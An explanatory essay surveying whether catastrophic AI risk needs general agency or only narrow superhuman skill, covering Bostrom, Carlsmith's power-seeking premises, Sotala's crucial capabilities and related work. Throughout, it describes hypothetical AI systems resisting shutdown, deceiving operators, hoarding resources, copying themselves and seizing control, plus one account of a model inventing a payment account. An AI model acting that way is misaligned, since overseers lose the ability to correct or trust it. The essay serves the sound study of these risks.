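# Does catastrophic AI risk require general agency, or is narrow superhuman skill enough?

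## What do "general", "agentic" and "narrow" mean, and what counts as a catastrophe?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes, or helps people cause, serious harm on a global scale. Among researchers who take this risk seriously, some think AI becomes that dangerous only when a single system is broadly competent and pursues its own goals. Others think superhuman skill in a few fields is enough if people direct it at a target or the system pursues a simple goal without restraint. Governments could leave specialised tools mostly alone and control the development of general agents if the first group is right, but would need to control some of those tools too if the second is.

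Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues guessed that 100 experts would give 100 related but different definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks). Definitions of "agent" and "narrow" vary almost as much.

### Four properties that come apart

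Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do and how easily it learns new ones. Narrow AI has little generality and is competent in only one or a few fields, such as protein design or finding software flaws. Agency is making and carrying out plans towards a goal, guided by a model of the world. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human decisions. It depends on deployment as well as ability, since the same model can draft an email for approval or send it without asking. Superhuman skill is performing a task better than the best human experts. General agency combines broad competence and agency in one system.

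An AI system can be agentic without having an inner life. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the example of a robot that crosses a room and does complex, goal-directed things there without having humanlike beliefs about the room.

The properties vary separately, as five kinds of system show.

| System | Generality | Agency | Autonomy | Superhuman skill |
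|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Very low: one task | None: it returns a structure | Low: people choose the input and use the output | Yes, at that task |
| Auction bidding bot | Very low | Slight: it follows a rule or one fixed measure | High: it bids without approval | In speed, seldom in judgement |
| Self-driving car | Low: driving and navigation | Considerable, within driving | High | Not required for the job |
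| Question-answering language model | High | Low: the user sets the goal and acts on the answer | Low | In places |
| Frontier agent: a leading language model with tools and memory | High | High | Whatever its deployer allows | In places |

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's top scientists at that task, but it does no planning. A bidding bot, by contrast, acts autonomously all day with almost no understanding of anything.

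Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy and generality. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model they graded with its tools switched on, gets 3 for each. The car is therefore more autonomous even though it is narrower. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, also gets 3 for autonomy, with 1 for generality, but all it does is choose moves in a game. So a high autonomy grade is no guide to how much damage a system could do.

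Their grades for a model can also change when it gets tools, memory or extra reasoning, even if the underlying model stays the same. They graded ChatGPT-3.5 as unable to act online, and a person had to start each task and check the result. A model of that kind starts to look like an agent once it has a browser and a loop that feeds its output back to it. This makes it hard to sort AI permanently into safe tools and dangerous agents, because the label applies to the model together with everything connected to it, and a user can often change that setup.

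### The triple intersection

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre bases a well-known argument on a similar separation. He objects to "human-level AI" as a target because people differ enormously at any given task, and because a machine will be far above them in some abilities and well below them in others. He proposes three properties instead: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence", which is high in all three, and as of March 2025 he thought only humans met that description. "Full" AGI, as he defines it, requires top-expert performance on essentially all human cognitive tasks, which no single person manages.

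Aguirre claims that danger grows as the properties overlap. *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of Keep the Future Human, lists systems with only one property as the least troublesome: the bidding bot (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and AlphaGo (intelligence). Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and would take major effort to manage. He would not build systems with all three.

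By 2026 safety researchers were using the same three dimensions to sort their methods by which property each one limits. Confining an agent to a sealed-off computing environment limits its autonomy. "Unlearning", a family of techniques that suppress what a model knows about a hazardous subject, limits its generality. Giving an easy job to a weaker model limits intelligence. A future self-driving car that beats every human driver illustrates why limiting one property could help. It would have autonomy and intelligence, but it could do nothing except drive, so it is hard to see how it would escape human control.

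That reassurance applies only to loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. A protein-design tool that does exactly what its user asks is under human control, but it is still dangerous if the user wants a weapon.

Aguirre's scheme also does not treat agency separately. His "autonomy" combines long-range planning, which is an ability, with freedom from oversight, which is largely someone's decision. The bidding bot scores high on autonomy even though it does almost no planning. Determining whether catastrophe requires an agent means distinguishing the ability to plan from permission to act without oversight.

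### Other ways of drawing the lines

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. It measures performance mostly against adults who have the relevant skill: "competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than every human. Generality has only two values, narrow and general. The chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold are both rated superhuman and narrow, while AlphaGo is one level lower, at virtuoso.

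Their paper rates autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers choose the level and may have good reason to choose a low one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates the scheme highly on this point because it specifies that autonomy is a feature of how people and the system interact, not a requirement for generality.

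Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think it is too crude to class systems as either general or not. They grade generality in steps, from mastery of a single game, to a family of related tasks, to several unlike domains, to most human cognitive work, to all of it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, notes that Morris and colleagues look at the minimum performance a system reaches across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at how many tasks it masters and how varied they are. A graded scale suits the present question better, because a model that had mastered virology, chemistry and programming but little else would be hard to classify as either "narrow" or "general".

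They add two dimensions. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to many interrelated subgoals that the system must balance and put in order. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. They distinguish simulated settings, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where the system affects the world only through people. The mediated case is the most relevant to arguments about narrow AI, because a system that can only give answers has real effects if someone acts on its answers.

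Their account treats generality as one of the four properties that make up agency, so a system becomes more of an agent as it gets broader. This does not suit the debate, because asking whether catastrophe requires agency then partly means asking whether it requires generality. A brilliant, single-minded planner in one field would also count as less of an agent by definition. The definitions above allow such a planner to be both narrow and agentic.

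Calling a system "general" is partly a judgement, because nobody can yet measure generality well. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to *Levels of AGI*, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. It proposes a taxonomy of cognitive abilities as a first step.

### Why frontier models are not clean cases of narrow AI

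Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, supply much of the evidence in this debate, and they fit neither label neatly. Some people call language models narrow because their basic training consists of one task, predicting text. Aguirre thinks this is misleading, and he seems right, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a broad system. People also use these models for legal questions, coding, cooking and coping with grief.

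A general system can perform unevenly across tasks. *Levels of AGI* grades a general system by what it can do on most tasks, so a system can be superhuman at some of them and still get a low overall grade. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at the lowest general level, "emerging", although they already judged them "competent" at short essays and simple code. The models have improved a great deal since then, so those grades are out of date, but the models still have what is usually called a jagged profile, meaning they are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others. Morris and colleagues saw a safety problem in the order in which systems gain skills, and gave the example of a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

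Suppose a frontier model helps a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The help may draw on expert biology, but also on understanding a muddled question, noticing what the novice has misunderstood and explaining it more simply. A protein-structure predictor has none of that breadth, so the case would not prove that narrow skill is enough. It would not show that catastrophe needs general agency either, since the novice had the goal and carried out the procedure.

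### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A catastrophe is serious harm on a global scale, with ten million deaths as a working threshold. This threshold is a convention, and other writers set it differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts it at roughly 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people, but counts everyone affected, not only those killed. Its historical examples include the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people.

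An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The standard definition, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes, is wider and covers all intelligent life originating on Earth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment as existential catastrophes. It excludes disasters that people can recover from, however terrible.

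A catastrophe is existential if it is permanent, however many people it kills. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would have ten times the death toll needed to count as a catastrophe, but humanity would very probably recover, as it did after the 1918 pandemic. A totalitarian regime that no one could ever remove might kill far fewer people, yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists it among the existential cases. Making a catastrophe permanent may require different abilities from an AI system than killing people does.

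### Three readings of "requires"

"Catastrophic AI risk requires general agency" can mean that *any* AI catastrophe requires it. This is the strongest reading and the easiest to refute, because it takes only one credible route to ten million deaths without a general agent. The AI must make a difference, so an attacker who would have succeeded with a textbook and a search engine does not count.

The claim can also be that an *existential* catastrophe requires general agency. A specialised tool that helped to kill tens of millions of people would not refute this version. Aguirre's view is close to this. He holds that the risks of tools are not existential, but warns that tools could give dangerous capabilities to people who now lack them.

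Or the claim may be that the most likely AI catastrophe involves a general agent. This is a forecast rather than a requirement, and it depends on what developers build as well as on what could go wrong. Aguirre observed in 2025 that companies were turning their efforts towards autonomous, expert-level, general-purpose agents. If they succeed, such agents could be the most common source of disaster even though a narrower system would have been enough. People who argue about AI risk often switch between these readings, and may then treat a good argument for the forecast as an argument that only general agents are dangerous.

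### The two views

The case for general agency starts from how people respond once they notice harm. They switch the system off, arrest its user, patch the software or close the borders. A narrow system cannot counter these moves because they lie outside its field. A system broad enough to understand them, with a goal that they would frustrate, could foresee them and plan around them for as long as people resisted. On this view, that ability is what turns a disaster into a permanent defeat. Aguirre accordingly regards the risks of well-governed tools as similar to those of other powerful technologies, but superhuman general agents as beyond control. Morris and colleagues likewise expect most existential concerns to emerge at their top two levels of general performance, where a system that outperforms its operators across a broad range of tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified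 goal.

The argument that narrow skill is enough starts from the fact that people already have goals, plans and general competence, and that a few of them want to do enormous harm. Aguirre himself notes that a malicious person with enough money could hire chemists today to design a new chemical weapon, and that the obstacles are the money, the recruiting and the chemists' consciences. A capable and obedient machine could remove those obstacles without having any goals of its own. Harm that people direct an AI system to cause is called misuse. Morris and colleagues expect human actions, whether malicious or careless, to be the main source of risk from every kind of narrow AI. Some who hold this view also point to simple-goal algorithms, which optimise one fixed measure, such as clicks or profit, with little or no model of the wider world, and may cause large-scale harm that nobody intended.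 To support the misuse argument, proponents have to show that attackers have been held back more by a lack of skill than by a lack of materials, money or will.

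## Why did the classic argument centre on general agents?

The classic argument began as a claim that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which described several "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. Even without malice, a goal-seeking system would try to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, avoid damage and acquire resources. For example, a chess program that understood its situation would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot win a game while it is off.

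Omohundro (2009) also claimed, in a conference talk with the same title as his paper, that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on a particular architecture as it learned and improved itself. The paper describes self-improving systems that come close to rational economic behaviour and represent their goals as utility functions, which score outcomes by desirability. If he was right, a designer who started with something other than an agent could still end up with one.

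### From a goal to control of the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these ideas into a full argument that AI poses an existential risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field of interest, so generality was part of the argument from the start.

Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have a goal that people find worthless. His best-known example is an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

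He then adds instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. His list includes survival, keeping the final goal unchanged, greater cognitive ability, better technology and more resources. The paperclip maximiser has reason to survive because there will be fewer paperclips if it doesn't. It has reason to acquire resources because basic ones such as time, space, matter and free energy could serve almost any goal, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* notes.

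These intermediate goals put the system in conflict with people, who would want to switch it off or change its goal once they understood what it was doing. A weak system would lose that conflict, so it would do better to cooperate until it was strong. Bostrom's argument ends with a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead in technology and other resources big enough for one actor to dominate the world completely. A superintelligence with that lead could pursue its goal whether or not anyone objected. Gaining the lead against opposition would probably take research, hacking, persuasion and strategy together, which is why generality matters so much in Bostrom's version.

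### Carlsmith's three properties

The most careful version of the argument asks for less. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden leap in ability, on self-improvement and on a single actor that comes to dominate the world. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He is concerned with AI systems that have three properties:

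- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** it has agency, with the emphasis on planning.
- **Strategic awareness:** the models of the world it plans with are accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

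Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). AlphaGo plans, but it is not an APS system because its model of the world covers only the Go board. Self-driving cars also plan, but he doubts that they have strategic awareness either. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a language model an agentic planner, because the model may not be choosing its words to advance any objective.

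The phrase "some set of tasks" means an APS system does not have to be better than people in every field. It could be the world's best hacker and mediocre at almost everything else. Carlsmith thinks specialisation would help with safety. A system skilled at one kind of science, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. But he thinks specialised APS systems could still be very dangerous, since one might copy itself onto computers across the world and another might design a novel virus. His list of power-granting tasks is close to what the researcher Kaj Sotala calls crucial capabilities.

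Strategic awareness still requires broad understanding, even in a system with few superhuman skills. To predict what would happen if humans tried to shut it down, a system has to know something about computers, institutions and human behaviour. So Carlsmith's dangerous system can fall short of full general agency, but it is still far broader than a Go program or a protein-structure predictor.

All of this can be spread across several programs. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with separate modules. One generates plans, one predicts their effect on earnings, one predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and one splits the chosen plan into smaller tasks. No single module has the objective of maximising the company's earnings, but the combined system plans strategically towards it. This possibility complicates K. Eric Drexler's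 proposal to use collections of AI services in place of general agents.

### Why power-seeking is different from an accident

Carlsmith concentrates on agents because a power-seeking agent would understand the people trying to contain it and work against them. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, and the damage from a plane crash is also passive. Pathogens and computer viruses come closer, since selection or design has fitted them to replicate, but they don't understand the people trying to contain them.

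He illustrates the difference with an AI system that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but it would threaten humanity's whole future only if the system also tried to gain or keep power, for instance by hacking into more computers or resisting removal from the grid. Otherwise the system can do only as much damage as its control of the grid allows, and people can notice the fault and correct it.

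So the argument needs a reason to expect power-seeking, and instrumental convergence provides one. Carlsmith argues that if an APS system has problematic objectives and plans strategically to achieve them, we should by default expect it to seek power in some circumstances. We can think of power here as the number of options an agent has. Having more options usually makes it more likely to reach an outcome it prefers.

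By 2021, some simple experimental evidence suggested that AI agents can learn to control resources without being directly rewarded for it. OpenAI had trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, but gave neither team a direct reward for touching objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith is careful about how much this proves, because it is unclear how much the agents were planning, if at all.

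Many people seek little power, which looks like evidence against instrumental convergence, but Carlsmith thinks this mostly reflects their circumstances. Most people would not find it worth devoting their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He takes more seriously the objection that evolution made humans power-seeking and AI systems will have a different history. Developers would be training against visible power-seeking, which evolution was not. A system might then have bad objectives but never consider plans that involve seizing power. He calls that "a delicate dance", since the system would have to keep overlooking plans it could recognise would work.

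The goal's time horizon also matters. An agent that cares only about the next hour has less reason to spend months gaining people's trust. Carlsmith thinks short-term goals might reduce the risk, but he expects demand for AI systems that run factories, manage experiments and pursue other long-term aims.

Some researchers have tried to support instrumental convergence mathematically, with theorems about when agents seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. To support the existential argument, any such theorem must show that agents have reason to disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that they have reason to keep their options open. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could prove false, and names it among the places where his abstractions are most likely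 to mislead.

### The six premises

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The right-hand column marks the premises that involve agency or breadth.

| Premise | Probability (April 2021) | Agency or breadth? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Agency, and breadth of understanding |
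| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Agency, and breadth of understanding |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Agency |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Agency |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Agency, and breadth in one system or across several |
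| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Neither |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not publish new figures for each premise. He asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

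The first five premises all involve agency. Without it, there is no reason to expect the power-seeking in premises 3 to 5. Breadth matters less, mostly because strategic awareness requires broad understanding. It matters more in premise 5, where AI systems have to overcome everything people try in response. Even there, Carlsmith counts the combined effect of many failures, so several specialised agents might do what Bostrom expected of one superintelligence. Premise 6 is a judgement about the value of a future that humans no longer control, and it would be just as plausible if something other than an AI agent had taken that control away.

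Carlsmith also separates a disaster from a permanent defeat. The probabilities of his first four premises multiply to about 13.5%, which is his implied chance that power-seeking AI causes trillion-dollar damage by 2070. He compares that damage to roughly six Hurricane Katrinas. If that happens, he gives only a 40% chance that nearly everyone goes on to lose power permanently, because a shock of that size might prompt the world to respond effectively.

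His doubts about premise 2 matter most for narrow AI. He gave it a 20% chance of being false, mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out not to be very useful, for instance if collections of specialised systems can do the work. He thought people had a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine would need for a given task. Few expected a car to drive itself with so little understanding of its surroundings.

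### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, think the classic argument rests on an equivocation (*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, 2021). They reduce the argument to two premises that together are supposed to establish an existential risk. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

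They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, a greater degree of what humans have. Humans can reflect on their goals and change the ones they find wanting, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal that someone else has set. That kind of intelligence can serve any goal, but a chess program has plenty of it and is no threat to anyone, because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

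The chess program would become dangerous only if it could reason beyond the game and realise that more electricity, or fewer humans, would help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could reason that broadly would stop there. They imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that works out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They see no principled reason why a system that can think of this could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

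Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could ask whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, it would need a standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing its goal is usually a bad idea. An unusual exception would be if a more powerful AI promised it a huge number of paperclips for switching to conservation and threatened to destroy it if it refused.

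Häggström makes a similar point about moral beliefs. The improved AlphaGo could understand that killing people causes suffering and still not care. He thinks understanding would make it care only if three contested claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them is compelled to act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but concedes that his reply fails if they are. Even then, humans might not be safe, because if the objective truth were that pleasure should be maximised, a moral machine might replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

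Häggström seems to have the stronger argument about goals, because understanding a value seems different from holding it. A con artist can understand honesty very well without being honest. But Müller and Cannon are right that a system cannot become dangerous in Bostrom's way while its understanding is confined to one game. Carlsmith's concept of strategic awareness is designed to cover that broader understanding. Müller and Cannon's conclusion is also less reassuring than it first appears, because they say that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this might amount to a catastrophic risk.

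### Can people supply the missing agency?

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that have capability, planning and strategic awareness. Some of his critics answer that a catastrophe requires all three, but that people can supply the planning and awareness.

Bostrom's paperclip story can be altered so that a person supplies the agency. In the original, the system's goal is to make paperclips, and it predicts that people may get in its way and plans to overcome them. In the altered version, the system is just as good at carrying out tasks, but it has no strategy of its own and no understanding of its place in the world. A person who wants power breaks an ambition into steps the system can carry out, makes the decisions at critical moments, conceals what is going on, and runs more copies as the plan succeeds. Everyone else could still die or permanently lose any say in the future. Stuxnet,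 the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small real example of this division of labour, since the people behind it supplied the target and the plan.

An obvious reply is that the person and the machine together make up an APS system. As a pair, they have Carlsmith's three properties: advanced capability, planning towards an objective and an understanding of power. The only difference is that the machine does not have all three by itself.

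This describes the pair correctly, but it gives up the claim that the *AI system* must be an agent. Whether the agent is the system or its user matters a great deal for safety. Teaching a model to have good objectives doesn't help if the dangerous objectives belong to its user. Police and intelligence agencies have experience with human conspirators, who have to communicate, buy things and trust each other. People are also slow, have to sleep and can direct only so many systems at once, whereas an autonomous agent could supervise thousands of copies of itself.

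That last difference weakens the altered story as an example of *existential* catastrophe. The would-be ruler has to respond to every countermeasure, and each response waits for a human decision. Holding power permanently would be harder still, because rulers die and their allies turn on them. A system that could take over the regime's surveillance, planning and defence might solve these problems, but it would then look much more like an agent. The example also requires a tool with broad abilities. A tool that could help one person control infrastructure, deceive the public and defeat all opposition would have many superhuman skills, even if it had no goals. The example is therefore a better argument against the need for agency than against the need for generality.

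A non-existential catastrophe could require much less human involvement, because an attacker who wanted only to kill would not need to hold power afterwards.

### Is the danger in the agent or in the plan?

In a written conversation in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed about AI systems that only answer hypothetical questions about how to achieve something very difficult. People would decide whether to carry out the answers. Ngo thought systems of roughly this kind might do valuable intellectual work without having the motives that make an agent dangerous.

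Yudkowsky thought this missed the source of the danger, which he saw as the search that finds plans strong enough to work. To reliably achieve a very hard result, he argued, a plan has to deal with whatever might stop it. Such a plan will tend to include steps for gathering resources, preparing for opposition and keeping people from interfering, whoever carries it out. Instrumental convergence would then apply to plans as well as to agents. Requiring a human to approve or carry out the plan would remove little of the danger if the human could not tell what it would do.

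Carlsmith counts a system as planning agentically only if it chooses its outputs to promote an objective, so merely generating a plan is not enough. He allows that a system that only answers questions could qualify, since it might choose its answers for their effects. Yudkowsky's worry applies even to a system that does not choose its answers this way, as long as the search behind them is powerful enough.

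Neither man persuaded the other, and their disagreement depends partly on facts nobody had. Ngo's approach has a real advantage if people can inspect a plan step by step and reject the steps they dislike, but it loses much of that advantage if the best plans for hard problems depend on details too complicated for people to follow. The subject of the search also matters. A program that searches for protein shapes will not come up with a plan to mislead its users, because its model contains no users, but a program that searches over ways to change the world might. So Yudkowsky's position, if correct, weakens the requirement for agency but leaves the requirement for a broad model of the world mostly in place.

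### Systems that work against correction

Carlsmith's argument supports the claim that if people build strategically aware agents with bad objectives, some of those agents may prevent people from correcting the mistake. The usual pattern of accident, investigation and repair could then fail. This is a reason to treat such agents differently from other dangerous technology, and it explains why the argument centres on existential catastrophe.

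He does not claim that this is the only route to disaster. His probability estimate excludes cases in which AI systems give too much power to the wrong people, and cases in which AI systems with bad objectives cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power. He regards power-seeking as the most salient route to existential catastrophe from *unintended* AI behaviour, a claim that does not cover deliberate misuse. Suppose a specialised system without any objectives designed a virus, and a person released it. Shutting down the system would not stop the virus, even though the system would not resist.

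## Can a system that is weak at most things still be catastrophic?

A system that is weak at most things can cause a catastrophe only if its weaknesses are irrelevant or something else makes up for them. If a system designs a virus, for example, its other skills make no difference once someone has released the virus, but they might matter a great deal before then, because somebody has to make the virus, keep it alive and avoid arrest.

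### How uneven are AI systems?

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gave a talk in October 2025, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, about AI systems that keep improving while staying bad at a confusing mixture of things. The leading models of 2024 got about half the answers right on GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions that a web search does not easily answer, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop for its staff, Claude chose stock, set prices and chatted with customers, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss and sometimes told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

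More recent models are uneven in other ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on a test of command-line work, ahead of its competitors. But the 2026 news article *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* describes it as poor at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how uneven AI systems' abilities are by scoring them on ten abilities, each worth ten points. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results.

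| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

As of August 2026, the project's website listed no later model, so these scores describe systems well behind the current best. The score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 between the two models, so a weakness that makes one system safe may be gone from its successor.

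Adding up the points lets a system make up for a complete failure in one ability by excelling in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks this overstates how general the models are. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where the s values are the scores for each ability. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls the weak scores count for more. At p = −1 a single zero pulls the whole result down to zero, which is what GPT-5's memory score does to it. Fourati's own measure averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1. It gives GPT-5 24%, compared with an ordinary average of 58% (he used a figure one point above the current one).

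Fourati's method makes sense for deciding whether a system is general, but it is a poor guide to danger because no attack uses all ten abilities equally. A program could write malware without being able to follow a rhythm, but being unable to store new memories would seriously handicap it in a plot that took months. Hendrycks and colleagues separate AGI from "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could design and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. They note that such strategically important systems could arrive before or after AGI. However, the definitions require producing the pathogen or carrying out the attack, so a system that only helped with the design would not qualify.

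### Crucial capabilities

*AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says that the first society-wide risks from AI will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. The article makes an exception for loss of control, which it says does depend on AGI. Its main example of narrow danger is a malicious expert who uses a model with powerful biological capabilities to develop a new weapon. It also compares such AI to a gun in the hands of a toddler. The comparison is a little misleading, because a gun is a finished weapon that the toddler only has to fire, while the expert has much more left to do and needs expertise to do it.

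Kaj Sotala worked the idea out more carefully in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). He considers a system that has the abilities needed to take over the world and no others. It would not be a superintelligence, but people would have just as much reason to fear it. He calls such abilities *crucial capabilities* and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, each of which could do major damage. He does not claim the list is complete, and he thinks crucial capabilities could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence.

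Sotala also sets a lower bar than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which requires complete domination of the world. An AI system could destroy civilisation and itself in the same attack without ever dominating the world. Sotala therefore introduces the *major strategic advantage*, a large enough lead in technology or other resources to put human society at risk of a catastrophe, which he, too, defines as at least ten million deaths.

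The lower threshold affects when an AI system with its own goals might attack. In Bostrom's story, the system benefits from waiting. Sotala points out that a mediocre system might expect a stronger rival to appear, and attack despite poor odds because they would only get worse. He imagines several such systems doing catastrophic damage before people contain them. They would still need agency, and enough understanding of the world to know that they had rivals. Sotala's scenarios therefore weaken the requirement for all-round superhuman skill much more than the requirement for an agent. A person could also use a crucial capability, but then the danger would come from that person's plan.

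Bostrom had already listed six similar "cognitive superpowers" in *Superintelligence*: intelligence amplification (making itself or other AI smarter), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has a superpower if it greatly excels at that task. Bostrom expected a full superintelligence to have all six, but he thought one could lead to the rest. A system that was superb at improving AI could give itself the other five, and one that was superb at strategy could plan how to acquire them, for instance by getting human programmers to improve it. A system that was good only at hacking seems less likely to gain the others without some skill at strategy as well.

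### Defining the danger by its effect

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The transformation must also be one that no group of people could stop or reverse, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. This definition depends on the technology's effects and does not require general intelligence or goals. They use "AI system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, so a tool, an agent or a society of machines could be prepotent.

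Their definition does not require the transformation to be harmful, but they expect that humanity would not survive most prepotent technology unless people took great care. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. A global change that nobody could stop could violate one of those conditions in many ways.

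Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence because they think it assumes more ability than the danger requires, and because Bostrom's reasons for calling it unstoppable assume something like a rational agent. They look for "minimum viable existential risks", and suggest three abilities that could each be enough:

- **Technological autonomy:** outperforming the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals.
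- **Replication speed:** copying itself and consuming resources faster than civilisation can intervene.
- **Social acumen:** manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources.

Technological autonomy is broad, since it covers most of science and engineering. Social acumen would require a detailed understanding of people and politics. Replication speed is the best candidate for a single limited ability that could cause a catastrophe. Critch and Krueger give the analogy of a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent. The virus only has to get past the immune system, a problem in a single domain.

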